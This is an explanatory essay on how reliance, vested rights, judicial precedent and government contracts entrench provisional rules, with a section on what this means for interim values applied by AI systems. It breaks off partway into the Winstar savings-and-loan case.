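# How precedent, contracts and acquired rights make provisional rules hard to undo, and what this means for values carried out by AI

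## Why a provisional rule becomes harder to undo once people act on it

An interim norm is a rule or value that people adopt for the time being, intending to revise it later. Examples include trial licences, temporary zoning rules and an agency's first guidance on a new product. Interim norms tend to get harder to revise with age because people build, buy, sign contracts and make plans around whatever rule is in force. When the rule changes, courts and legislatures protect some of them from the loss. Lawyers worked out many of these protections in disputes over land, contracts, pensions and public licences. The same protections now bear on the newer question of whether AI systems could safely act on provisional values while people are still deciding what they value.

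Suppose a town council allows small workshops on a residential street. The councillors are unsure about the change, so they make the permission provisional and promise to review it in three years. A joiner builds a workshop and opens it. Towards the end of the third year, a potter gets a building permit and pours the foundations. An upholsterer buys an empty lot, checks with the planning office that the rules allow workshops, and pays an architect, but hasn't yet applied for a permit. When the three years end, the neighbours are tired of the vans, and the council votes to end workshops on the street.

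All of them have a reliance interest, meaning what a person stands to lose because they acted on a rule that later changed. The joiner could lose a building and a livelihood, the potter her foundations, and the upholsterer some drawings and whatever the lot cost above its value as a house plot. Courts don't count all of this. The reliance they count in a person's favour is called legitimate reliance, and a layperson might not guess what qualifies in American land law.

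*But I Already Bought the Lot and Had the Plans Made* (Owens, 2011) sets out the North Carolina rule. An owner whom no statute protects must show substantial spending, good faith, reliance on a valid government approval (where the law requires one) and harm if the new rule applies. The potter is protected, because in that state a building permit is enough by itself. The upholsterer is not, because she had no approval. She hired the architect to prepare her application before any permit existed, so she can't have spent that money in reliance on one, and the price of the land doesn't count either. Even a letter from the planning office would only have told her what the law was that day. If she had filed her application before the vote, she could have chosen to stay under the old rules. Most states require more. The law-book chapter *Vested Rights* gives the majority rule as a building permit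 plus substantial construction or similar steps in reliance on it. Under that rule, the potter would have to argue that foundations are substantial enough.

The joiner is in a better position, because she probably has an acquired right, which is a legal entitlement held under the old rule that a later change must respect or pay for. American lawyers usually call this a "vested right". In *Vested Rights and the Presumption of Lawful Use*, MacLeod (2026) analyses it as a right joined to an immunity, so that other people lack the legal power to take it away. In its strongest form, even a legislature offering full payment cannot take the right away, but MacLeod thinks few rights are this strong. Most vested rights can be taken away if the other side meets some condition, such as paying compensation or proving that the owner broke the law or abandoned the use.

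A standard example is a business that was operating lawfully when the zoning changed, which planners call a nonconforming use. In a 1977 Colorado case that MacLeod describes, three house trailers already on a lot when the county banned them could stay, but those that arrived later had to go. The joiner can sell this kind of right along with her workshop. The potter's protection rests on the unfairness of changing the rules on someone midway, so in some states it is personal to her and wouldn't pass to a buyer of the half-built pottery.

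The council's vote can also affect past conduct to different degrees. A prospective change, such as a ban on new workshops, governs only future conduct. A retroactive change also alters the legal effect of past conduct, as fining the joiner for last year's sawing would. Ordering her to close next month is harder to classify, because the order formally governs only the future but wipes out the value of something she lawfully did years ago. In 1814, Supreme Court justice Joseph Story read New Hampshire's constitution as covering her sort of complaint. He considered a statute retrospective if it impaired vested rights, even if it operated only from the day it passed. Federal due process law gives less protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026), the Supreme Court has held that a law readjusting rights and burdens isn't unlawful merely because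 it upsets settled expectations.

### Four obstacles to going back

A legal rule can make it harder for the council to change its mind. It can forbid the change, require the council to pay for it, limit it to future cases, or require stronger reasons for it.

Outright prohibition is the rarest obstacle to undoing a rule. The US Constitution bars retroactive punishment, so the council can't criminalize work that was legal when the joiner did it. Several state constitutions also forbid retrospective laws that take away vested rights. MacLeod quotes a Colorado statute that goes further and bars local governments from using what planners call amortization, a popular workaround in which a town lets a nonconforming use continue for a few more years and then shuts it down.

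More often, the council can do what it wants if it pays. A taking is a government act that seizes property, or restricts it so severely that the government owes compensation. Serkin (2011), in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, points out that a government can use compulsory purchase (eminent domain, in American usage) to buy back control over its predecessors' choices, as well as to assemble land for roads. He finds something similar in contracts. A town's promise never to change its zoning is largely unenforceable, but courts may uphold a promise to pay if the town changes it. Under such a rule, the joiner's workshop can still close, and the argument is over who bears the cost.

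Or the new rule may bind only those who come later. The statute in Story's 1814 case made landowners pay for improvements that other people had built while occupying their land. Story would have accepted it for improvements built after it passed, but he refused to apply it to those already standing. Courts sometimes limit their own new rulings in the same way. MacLeod recounts that the Illinois Supreme Court abolished the rule that local governments owed individual residents no duty to provide public services, but declined to apply the change to an earlier flood. When a federal statute is ambiguous, judges presume that Congress meant it to govern only the future. On the workshop street, this approach would let the joiner stay and keep newcomers out.

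The mildest obstacle to undoing a rule is having to give reasons for the change. Under stare decisis, judges follow earlier decisions unless they have a special reason to overrule them. Courts hold federal agencies to a version of this requirement, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). An agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is changing course, give good reasons, and take account of serious reliance on the old policy, but it doesn't have to show that the new reasons are better than the old ones.

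That case grew out of a temporary pause in enforcement. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration brought e-cigarettes under a law that made most of them illegal to sell without authorisation, then held off enforcement for two to three years so that manufacturers could apply. In 2021 it turned down more than a million applications for flavoured products. Two companies complained that the agency had judged them by different standards from those in its earlier guidance. The Court unanimously rejected most of their arguments. It found, for example, that the guidance had been so noncommittal about scientific evidence that the refusals weren't a change of position. It sent one dispute, about the companies' marketing plans, back to the lower court. An agency that hedges at the start evidently has more freedom to change its approach later. The Court did not decide whether the doctrine covers nonbinding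 guidance, so it is unclear how much protection people get when they rely on an agency's more tentative statements.

Under land law, a town council, like a federal agency, may need to justify reversing a decision. MacLeod notes that once an owner has relied on a permit, some state courts let the town withdraw it only for "good cause" or "public necessity".

### How this differs from formal entrenchment

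Despite these obstacles, a simple majority of the council can repeal its resolution at any meeting, but it can't apply the repeal to the joiner for free.

Entrenchment is any process that makes a rule harder to change than it was when people adopted it. Constitutional lawyers usually study formal entrenchment, which makes the procedure for changing a rule more demanding. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give as examples the supermajorities that the US Constitution requires for an amendment, and a hypothetical statute that declares itself unrepealable, which American legislatures may not pass. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, ranks degrees of formal entrenchment from provisional to permanent. At any strength, formal entrenchment takes effect as soon as lawmakers adopt it, whether or not anyone has relied on the rule, and it protects the rule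 for everybody. Protection for reliance, by contrast, starts at nothing, grows with each building, and covers only particular people, here the joiner and probably the potter but not the upholsterer. Councillors would know they were constraining their successors if they wrote a two-thirds requirement into their resolution, but they might not notice if they did so by letting three years go by.

Provisional rules can also become hard to undo for political reasons. Levinson and Sachs use the term "functional" entrenchment for cases like Social Security, the US public pension programme. Congress could repeal it by ordinary vote, but it survives because it created and mobilised its own defenders. The joiner's customers can vote too, so they could defend the rule in the same way.

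Serkin places all of this on one spectrum, from a town planting a tree where it might later want a street lamp to unrepealable legislation. New York's taxi medallions became much harder to take back over time. They began as licences that the city could revoke, but by the time Serkin wrote, single medallions had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars, apparently without anyone at city hall having planned it. The legal scholar Katrina Wyman, whose study he cites, argued that the city might have turned medallions into constitutionally protected property just by keeping them scarce and letting people trade them. The point was unsettled, and a federal appeals court had refused constitutional protection to taxi licences in Minneapolis.

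### Softening the change

A council can also soften a change of rule for people who acted on the old one. This is called transition relief, and *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (Masur and Nash, 2010) and *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) both survey its forms. With compensation, the council pays the joiner for some or all of what she loses. Grandfathering lets her continue under the old rule after it has changed for everyone else. A phase-in introduces the new rule in steps, perhaps with shorter hours in the first year and a ban on machinery in the second. With a delay, the whole of the new rule takes effect at a later date.

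The council may offer any of these out of kindness or to quiet opposition. It is harder to tell when the law requires it to offer one, and whether a less expensive form is enough. North Ogden, a city in Utah, let nonconforming uses continue for a set period and then ended them, as the state code allows. *Advisory Opinion 162* (2015), from Utah's Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman, concluded that this probably still violates the state and federal constitutions unless the city pays, because a few more years of use don't compensate the owner for losing the right. No Utah court had ruled on the question by then.

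### Provisional values and AI

Some proposals for advanced AI are structured like the council's resolution. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a January 2024 essay, assumes a world with an aligned superintelligence (roughly, an AI far more capable than people that does what they want). It considers the suggestion that people should then keep reflecting on their values, to avoid locking in a future they would later reject. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) imagines a global convention with one month to write a constitution for the period after human-level AI, covering questions such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month proved too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

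If AI systems were doing much of the work of government and business during that year, they would apply the provisional answers thousands of times a day. Each application would involve an AI-implemented value choice, meaning a choice about what matters, or whose interests count for how much, that an AI system applies in making or carrying out decisions. The hope is that people can undo these answers if they turn out to be wrong. But suppose a company receives a claim to some resource in space under the temporary constitution, borrows against it and launches a mission, and the delegates then decide that the allocation was unjust. Someone would then have to decide whether the company is more like the joiner or the upholsterer.

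MacAskill has a similar worry about lock-in, the extreme case of entrenchment, in which a feature of the world becomes stable for a very long time. He thinks short entrenchment can grow into lock-in, as when a government sure of ten years in power uses them to secure twenty more, and then forty. He adds that a minimal set of norms could harden in the same way without anyone having a grand plan. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's essay, replied that the convention itself looked like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. Reliance can lead to the same result even if no one wants to hold on to power, because people with sunk costs and a decent legal argument are enough to keep a rule in place. AI systems that enforced old rules to the letter could make this worse.

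How much to worry depends partly on what governments owe people like the joiner, which is disputed. Although Serkin worries about entrenchment, he thinks a world without binding contracts or vested rights would be a legal quicksand, and people who want to protect reliance start from that point. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, would generally leave losses with the people who suffer them, because he sees a change in the law as a risk much like any other. Others would entrench some rights and institutions on purpose, as the framers of constitutions do. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* leans toward this view, since its list of aims includes structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The list also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, and it isn't obvious how far anyone can have both.

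## The case for standing by a court's ruling because people relied on it

A court that doubts one of its own rulings is in much the same position as the town council. The US Supreme Court reserves the right to overrule any of its decisions, so each one is in effect provisional, though judges rarely call it that. In the meantime, people make plans that depend on the ruling. Under stare decisis, that reliance can be a reason to keep a ruling that the judges now think is wrong.

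### Who has to follow whom

A 2018 Congressional Research Service report on constitutional precedent explains that the doctrine has a vertical and a horizontal part. Under the vertical part, lower courts must follow the courts above them, so a trial judge who thinks the Supreme Court misread the law still has to apply its reading. Under the horizontal part, a court normally follows its own earlier decisions. Reliance matters mainly in these horizontal cases, because only then can judges choose whether to follow the precedent.

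When someone asks the Supreme Court to abandon a precedent, the justices can first try to distinguish the facts or read the old decision narrowly. If neither works, they have to keep the precedent or overrule it. To overrule it, they are supposed to have a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", beyond believing that it was wrong. Without some such requirement, the doctrine of precedent would have no effect, because judges would follow decisions they agree with anyway.

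The Supreme Court needs less reason to overrule a decision on the Constitution than one on a statute. Congress can rewrite a statute the Court has misread, but only a constitutional amendment or the Court itself can correct a misreading of the Constitution, and amendments have overturned just five Supreme Court precedents. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it right, but that the Court should be readier to correct its constitutional mistakes because in practice nobody else can. *In Search of Lost Reliance* (Brian Roberts, 2026) points out that judges have cited him ever since for both the strong and the weak version of the doctrine. The Court's greater willingness to overrule its constitutional decisions limits how entrenched a mistake can become, even though these decisions are the hardest for anyone else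 to undo.

Lawyers often take the factors for deciding whether to overrule a precedent from *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a Supreme Court case about takings. An earlier decision had required owners to go to state court before they could claim compensation under the federal Constitution. SCOTUSblog's *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* records that the justices overruled it by five votes to four and let owners sue in federal court as soon as a government takes property without paying. The factors are the quality of the old decision's reasoning, its consistency with related cases, its workability (whether other courts can apply the rule without constant trouble) and reliance. The first three concern how good the decision is as law, so only reliance can count in favour of a decision that is badly reasoned, inconsistent with other cases and hard to apply.

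The Supreme Court's list of factors for deciding whether to overrule a precedent keeps changing, as Barnes and Roberts (2026) show in *The Limits of Weakened Stare Decisis*. The majority in a 2018 case named five factors, a 2020 majority left out workability, and a 2022 majority added the nature of the old decision's error. In the 2020 case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that the Court had never explained how to analyse the factors together, and called the result a "muddle". He proposed asking whether the old decision was egregiously wrong, whether it had done serious harm, and whether overruling it would unduly upset people's reasonable reliance on it. His version is tidier, but a judge still has to decide how much reliance is too much to upset.

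### Why keep a ruling you think is wrong

Kozel (2013), in *Precedent and Reliance*, collects the usual arguments for precedent before attacking one of them. The most familiar is that precedent helps people plan. A business that knows how the courts will read a contract can commit itself for twenty years. Another argument is equal treatment, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer described as consistency over time. Two people with the same case should get the same answer even if one of them sues ten years later. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, didn't think that deciding one case wrongly could make it right to decide the next one wrongly too.

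Precedent also restrains judges. Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, thought it would be intolerable if the law changed every time the judges sitting on his court did, which was weekly. Justice Lewis Powell feared that without precedent the Constitution would be nothing more than what five justices say it is. This argument has some appeal even for people who dislike a particular precedent, since they can't be sure who will sit on the court next.

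Planning, equality and restraint are reasons for courts to follow precedent at all, whether or not anyone has acted on a given ruling. Varsava (2023), in *Precedent, Reliance, and Dobbs*, asks what a court owes people once the practice exists. She accepts that stability matters because it lets people form reliable expectations about their rights, which gives them more control over their lives, and not for its own sake. She also follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that respecting people's dignity partly means treating them as capable of planning their future. A court that drops a precedent therefore sets back the autonomy and dignity that precedent is meant to serve.

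She adds that overturning a ruling can surprise people unfairly. Courts have followed precedent for centuries and keep announcing how much they value it, so they are responsible for people's reliance on it. Suppose, to use her example, that a court sides with a business and air pollution gets worse. A judge may take that harm into account. But if an earlier ruling had given residents a right to clean air, and they had made plans based on it, the new decision would also do them an injustice, even if the air were no dirtier, because the court had led them to expect something else.

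On this view, courts owe people more stability than legislatures do. No legislature has promised to keep its laws as they are, and voters elect new members partly to change them. A legislature is also better able than a court to find out who will lose from a change and to reduce their losses. Varsava's argument would therefore help the joiner more against a court that reversed its own ruling on workshops than against the council.

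### What counts as reliance

For most of the Court's history, the people with reliance interests were owners, buyers and traders. In 1851 the justices overruled a decision about which courts could hear shipping cases, but said they would have felt bound by it if it had settled a question of property, because people would have signed contracts relying on it. In 1924 they declined to overturn a ruling that had affected many tracts of land for 23 years.

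The Supreme Court gave this tradition its modern wording in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Payne had been convicted of murdering a mother and her daughter, and at his sentencing hearing the surviving son's grandmother told the jury how much the boy missed his mother. The Court overruled recent precedents that had kept such testimony out of death penalty hearings. It said that considerations in favour of precedent are "at their acme" in cases about property and contract, where people have acted on the rules, and weaker in cases about procedure and evidence. That seems right as far as it goes, since few people make plans based on what a sentencing jury may hear.

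A year later, in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the Court kept the core of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. It did so partly because people had relied on the ruling, though not commercially. The Court said that people had organised their relationships and their view of their place in society around the availability of abortion if contraception failed, and that women's ability to control their reproductive lives had helped them take an equal part in the economy. Chief Justice William Rehnquist called this theory of reliance "undeveloped and totally conclusory" because he thought it rested on generalisations about the national psyche rather than evidence.

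Rehnquist's view prevailed thirty years later. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey* and counted only "concrete" reliance, the kind that arises when people need to plan ahead with great precision. As Brian Roberts recounts, Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that abortions are generally unplanned and that courts are poorly equipped to judge claims about how a ruling has shaped society. In *Casey*, the Court had described the need for precise planning as the classic situation in which reliance deserves protection, but in *Dobbs* it treated that situation as more or less the only one.

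Varsava thinks the Court was wrong even on its own terms, because people had also relied on the right to abortion in concrete ways. A clinic with years left on its lease would seem to qualify. She also thinks intangible reliance should count. The narrow test's one real advantage is that a judge can check a lease. But it favours people with paperwork. A woman who chose a long training course because she expected to control when she had children may lose more than the clinic's landlord, and would find that loss much harder to prove.

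Both political sides have appealed to broad forms of reliance. When the Court struck down a ban on gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the majority found that nobody had relied on the overruled precedent in a way worth protecting. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that countless laws and judgments rested on the idea that a majority's moral disapproval is enough to justify regulating sexual conduct. Brian Roberts concludes that the justices shape the reliance factor to reach results they already favour. He would stop counting some kinds of reliance and judge the strength of a precedent by more objective standards.

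*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts had deferred for forty years to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts denied that anyone had meaningfully relied on the doctrine, and said that it "affirmatively destroys" reliance because it let an agency change its reading as often as it liked. This is a fair point about regulated firms, which can't safely plan around a reading that the next administration may drop, just as the e-cigarette companies had little basis for relying on guidance that the Food and Drug Administration had hedged. It is less persuasive for Congress, which could have drafted statutes loosely for decades on the assumption that agencies would fill the gaps.

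### Congress as the party that relied

The Supreme Court directly addressed legislative reliance in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June by six votes to three. By statute, the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another commissioner without alleging any of these, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. Her case was supported by *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Court had upheld the same restriction for the same commission.

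Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the restriction violates the separation of powers. He thought later decisions had left little of *Humphrey's*, and the Court overruled whatever remained. He found that every *Knick* factor weighed against keeping the precedent. Its reasoning had depended on calling the commission's powers "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", the Court had since retreated from that reasoning, and lower courts couldn't agree on which agencies the precedent covered.

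The remaining issue was reliance. Slaughter argued that Congress had depended on *Humphrey's* when it designed agencies that the president couldn't control. "That is precisely the problem", Roberts replied. Congress might well have relied on the decision to take more power for itself, but in his view that reliance wasn't legitimate. He compared it to adverse possession, the land-law rule that someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. He wrote that no branch of government can acquire another's constitutional powers that way. In a footnote, he allowed that Congress's wishes might still bear on whether an agency should survive once a court has struck out its protection against removal.

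Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, described how Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's*. Within weeks of it, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to include the protection the Court had just approved. Congress was also reconsidering the same protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, and it waited for the decision before keeping the protection. Dozens of agencies followed. She quoted a 1991 case in which the Court said that precedent has added force when a legislature has acted on it. If the majority meant that Congress's reliance was improper because *Humphrey's* was wrong, she wrote, it "gets stare decisis backwards", since the doctrine is meant to keep some decisions that later judges think mistaken.

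She argued that ordinary Americans and regulated firms, as well as Congress, had planned on some government decisions depending on expertise and law, and not only on political favour. Roberts answered that the dissent had overlooked the most important reliance interest, the American people's reliance on their constitutional liberties. He argued that people know whom to blame and fire when one president is answerable for everything the executive does.

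Sotomayor's objection is a good one if the majority meant that nobody can legitimately rely on a wrong decision, because reliance would then never protect the decisions that need it. But the comparison with adverse possession suggests the majority meant only that a branch of government can't gain power at another's expense merely by exercising it for a long time. That rule is coherent, but it applies to Congress and not to a company that planned around an independent regulator. Roberts answered the company's reliance with an argument about accountability, which is part of the case that *Humphrey's* was wrong, and he didn't estimate what the company would lose.

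The narrower rule would also matter for interim norms. If a temporary constitution gave a council or agency new powers for a year, that body couldn't justify keeping them by pointing to how much it had done with them. People who had lived and traded under the body's decisions would be in a different position, and *Slaughter* offers little guidance on their situation.

Australia's High Court has treated legislative reliance more gently, though with a similar result. Barnes and Roberts describe a two-stage process in which a party needs the Court's leave to reopen a constitutional precedent before it can argue for overruling it. Judges often start from four considerations in a 1989 tax case: whether the precedent rested on a principle worked out carefully over several cases, whether its judges differed in their reasons, whether it has been more inconvenient than useful, and whether people have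 independently acted on it in a way that counts against reconsidering it. As in the United States, constitutional precedents get weaker protection. Justice Isaac Isaacs wrote in 1913 that it was not better for the Court to be "persistently wrong" than to be ultimately right.

In *NZYQ* (2023) the High Court unanimously overruled its roughly two-decade-old decision that the government could constitutionally detain some non-citizens indefinitely, even with no real prospect of deporting them. Parliament had legislated on the basis of that decision. The judges said that legislative reliance and administrative inconvenience deserved weight, but couldn't relieve them of their duty to give effect to the constitution. They thought the same considerations weighed against reopening the old decision's reading of the statute, which Parliament could have changed itself. The ruling led to the immediate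 release of 153 people. The Court has recently refused other requests to overrule its decisions, including two in 2025 on which all the judges agreed. Barnes and Roberts approve of a measured willingness to overrule constitutional decisions, but think it goes too far once the public sees it as politically motivated. They consider Australia better insulated from that danger than the United States, though not immune.

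### Everyone knew the ruling could fall

Kozel illustrates a problem with protecting reliance on precedent through a hypothetical. X tells Y what she plans to do, but warns him that she may change her mind, makes no promises, and describes the many times she has changed it before. If she changes it again, Y has no compelling complaint. Compensating him would be a windfall if he took precautions, and if he took none, he was either careless or gambling. The Supreme Court behaves much like X. It has said repeatedly that stare decisis is not "an inexorable command", and in *Payne* it counted its recent overrulings. It is therefore hard to see why the Court should keep a bad rule for the sake of people who ignored the warning.

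One argument for standing by a ruling is that many of the people who relied on it had no real choice. In the nineteenth century the US Supreme Court upheld paper money in decisions that someone could still, in theory, think mistaken. Nobody can sensibly expect a shopkeeper to refuse banknotes in case the Court overturns them. Kozel accepts this argument, but it doesn't help a corporation that arranged its business to exploit a favourable tax ruling. If the courts keep the ruling for the corporation's sake, everyone else has to live with a bad rule to protect the corporation from a risk it chose to take.

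Another reply is that even experts can't predict which precedents will be overruled. Kozel answers that homeowners can't predict storms either, and we still expect them to insure. Nobody sells insurance against a change in the law, as Masur and Nash found in their study of transition relief, but a company can reduce its risk by relying less on the favourable ruling. People also misjudge risks, and Kozel thinks this might justify protecting some of them, though probably not large firms with good lawyers. Still, anyone can see that a recent decision by a closely divided court is less secure than one every justice has treated as settled for two centuries.

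Perhaps, then, governments have an obligation to people who act on the law as it stands, and no general warning can remove it. Kozel doesn't rule this out, but he points out that stare decisis would be an odd way to meet that obligation, because a court can overrule a precedent despite any amount of reliance if the other reasons are strong enough. Precedent guarantees neither the old rule nor compensation, so it gives much weaker protection than the joiner's acquired right.

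Varsava answers the problem by comparing precedents to promises. It is reasonable to rely on a promise even though everyone knows that people break them. It may be reasonable even when the other person shows signs of wavering, particularly if that person has authority over you and you can't function without depending on them. In *Casey*, the Court also went further than usual by describing its decision as a kind of "promise of constancy".

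Kozel had denied that precedents are promises. He notes that the Court spoke of a promise only for rare rulings meant to end a national controversy, and qualified it even there. He is right that an ordinary ruling is not a promise. But his X, who warns Y that she may change course, is more candid than the Supreme Court. To match the Court's behaviour, she would also have to tell Y that she hardly ever changes course, that she needs a special reason to do so, and that his reliance would count as a reason not to. A sensible Y would then rely on her to some extent, and would have some complaint if she changed her mind lightly. Varsava's comparison establishes about that much, but it doesn't establish how much weight a court should give to a particular amount of reliance.

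### Reliance that the courts create

If courts assure people like Y that their reliance will count, people will rely on precedents more and hedge less. That creates more reliance to protect and makes the case for protecting it look stronger. If courts gave reliance no weight, people would take more precautions and lose less when a court overturned a ruling. The amount of reliance judges find is therefore partly a product of their own policy, so they can't justify the policy simply by pointing to that reliance.

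American sales tax shows how reliance can keep a ruling in place. In 1967 the Supreme Court exempted mail-order companies from collecting tax for states where they had no physical presence. In *Quill v. North Dakota* in 1992, the justices conceded that they might not have reached that result under their more recent case law, but they kept the exemption, partly because a large industry had grown up around it. They also observed that the exemption had probably contributed to that growth, so the ruling may have helped create the reliance that protected it. The exemption lasted another 26 years, until the Court overruled both decisions in 2018.

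Defenders of precedent can admit that the argument from reliance is circular and still deny that this defeats it. Varsava, borrowing from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, separates the reasons for having a practice of precedent from the reasons for following a particular precedent. The practice must be justified by its benefits for planning and autonomy. If it is, the fact that it created people's expectations is no objection. Promises also create the expectations that make it wrong to break them, and few people think that this discredits promising. However, the reply is only as good as the independent case for the practice, and that case supports a general habit of constancy better than it supports keeping any one bad decision.

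Kozel suggests that courts should ask how much disruption society would face from now on if everyone had to adjust to a reversal, rather than whether people were entitled to rely on the ruling. Past reliance then matters only as evidence of future disruption. Legislators will have to redraft statutes and police forces will have to retrain, whether or not they should have seen the change coming. This approach avoids arguments about who deserved what and allows courts to consider effects on people far from the original dispute. Kozel admits that it may undervalue fairness. Also, if courts keep a ruling because reversing it would be disruptive, people still have less reason to keep their arrangements easy to change, and the disruption from a reversal can keep growing.

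The reply from lack of choice works better here, because it concerns people who would have relied whatever the courts did. The shopkeeper would take banknotes under any theory of precedent, so protecting her doesn't encourage her to take more. The same would hold for people living under a temporary constitution, who would have to work, rent homes and raise children under whatever rules applied that year. But the company that borrowed against its claim to a resource in space could have waited for the delegates to finish. If a court gave its loan the same weight as the tenants' homes, other companies would have good reason to borrow early.

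## The case for holding governments to their contracts, and its limits

A contract is plainly a promise, though lawyers can argue about whether a precedent is one. In December 2008 Chicago's city council leased the city's parking meters to a private company for 75 years, in return for about $1.15 billion. The city spent most of the money within a few years. Under the lease, it often has to compensate the company when it takes metered spaces out of use, and this will still apply under some mayors who haven't been born yet. If a council wants a bus lane in 2060, for example, it may have to pay the company for the lost parking.

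If the council had set its parking policy by ordinance, any later council could have repealed it without paying anyone. A contract gives someone outside the government a right to performance or money, and each new council inherits that obligation, just as it inherits existing debts, whatever its members promised voters.

In the United States, the rules depend on which government made the promise. The Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states to pass any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and courts apply it to towns and cities too. The clause doesn't bind the federal government, but people can sue that government for damages when it breaks a contract.

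### When a state wants its promise back

The first big case arose from a corrupt land sale. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, covering much of what is now Alabama and Mississippi, for $500,000. The buyers had bribed nearly every legislator who voted for the sale, and nobody had asked the Native nations living there. Angry voters elected a new legislature, which annulled the sale in 1796. By then the buyers had resold much of the land to investors.

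In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court sided with the later buyers. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that one legislature can't stop the next from repealing ordinary laws. But he treated a land grant as a contract in which the seller implicitly promises not to take the land back, and he held that people who had paid for it without knowing of the fraud must keep their title. The bargain was very bad and the mandate for undoing it was clear, so the decision shows how much weight Marshall gave to the buyers' reliance. In 1814 Congress, which had since acquired the land from Georgia, set aside up to $5 million to settle the claims, ten times what Georgia had received.

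Nine years after *Fletcher*, the Court extended the idea from land grants to charters. New Hampshire's legislature had tried to turn Dartmouth College, chartered by George III in 1769, into a state university by adding trustees and a board of overseers. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the state couldn't rewrite it without the college's consent. The reasoning also covered business corporations. States could still reserve a power to amend the charters they granted, and many soon did.

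The Court then began to limit what these contracts could stop governments from doing. In 1785 Massachusetts had chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. The bridge made a lot of money, and in 1828 the legislature authorised a second bridge close by, which would become free within about six years. The first company sued because most people would then use the free bridge instead of paying its toll.

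In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Roger Taney refused to read a monopoly into the Charles River Bridge company's charter, which didn't promise one. He held that courts should interpret public grants narrowly, so that the public keeps whatever it hasn't clearly given away. He worried that if every old turnpike company had an implied right to its traffic, a state would have to buy it out before anyone could build a railway. Joseph Story dissented, arguing that investors wouldn't risk money on a bridge if the state could ruin them as soon as the bridge succeeded.

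After Taney's decision, a company could try to protect itself by getting a clearer contract, but in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) a company with a clear contract still lost. In 1867 Mississippi had given the company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, in return for a down payment and a share of the receipts. The state then adopted a constitution that banned lotteries. "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals," Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote for a unanimous Court. Lawyers call a state's general authority to protect health, safety and morals the police power. In Waite's view, anyone who accepts a lottery charter should know that the people can withdraw it.

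*Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) concerned private contracts. During the Depression, Minnesota let its courts give borrowers who had defaulted more time to save their homes and farms, until May 1935 at the latest. In the meantime, the Blaisdells had to pay their lender $40 a month. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes cited the real emergency, the reasonable payments to lenders and the end date. Justice George Sutherland objected that the framers had written the Contract Clause to stop states from rescuing debtors in hard times. He was probably right about the history. Still, the law had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and this helped it survive.

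Courts are more suspicious when a state releases itself from its own contract. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised the bondholders of their joint port agency that they would limit the agency's spending on passenger rail. They repealed the promise in 1974 to help pay for public transport. In *United States Trust v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal by four votes to three. It deferred less to the state's view of what was reasonable and necessary because the state stood to gain from escaping its own obligations. A state can't give up its police power by contract, but it can make financial promises that courts will enforce.

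The Court restated the test in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary of his life insurance. Minnesota later passed a law that cancels such a choice automatically on divorce. The couple divorced, he died without updating the policy, and she and his children both claimed the money. A judge now works through the following questions:

1. Is there a contract? When someone claims that a statute itself made a promise, judges presume that the legislature was only setting policy.
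2. Does the new law substantially impair the contract? The judge considers how far it undermines the bargain, whether it upsets reasonable expectations, and whether the person could have protected or restored their rights.
3. If it does, is the law an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose? If it isn't, the law can't stand.

Melin lost on the second question, by eight votes to one. Justice Kagan reasoned that most people don't want an ex-spouse to collect, that divorce courts could already reassign the policy, and that Sveen could have kept Melin as beneficiary by sending in a form. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the point of life insurance is largely to choose who gets the money. He also doubted that the clause lets judges weigh impairments against public purposes at all. Its text gives him some support, since it makes no exception for reasonable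 impairments.

### Changing the rule and paying for it

The federal government faced a similar problem in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the early 1980s many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent money for homes, were failing. The federal fund that insured their deposits couldn't afford to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions and outside investors to take over the failing ones, and offered the buyers favourable accounting rules. A buyer could treat the gap between a failed institution's debts and its assets as an asset called supervisory goodwill. The buyer could count this goodwill towards the capital it had to hold, and write it off over as long as 40 years.

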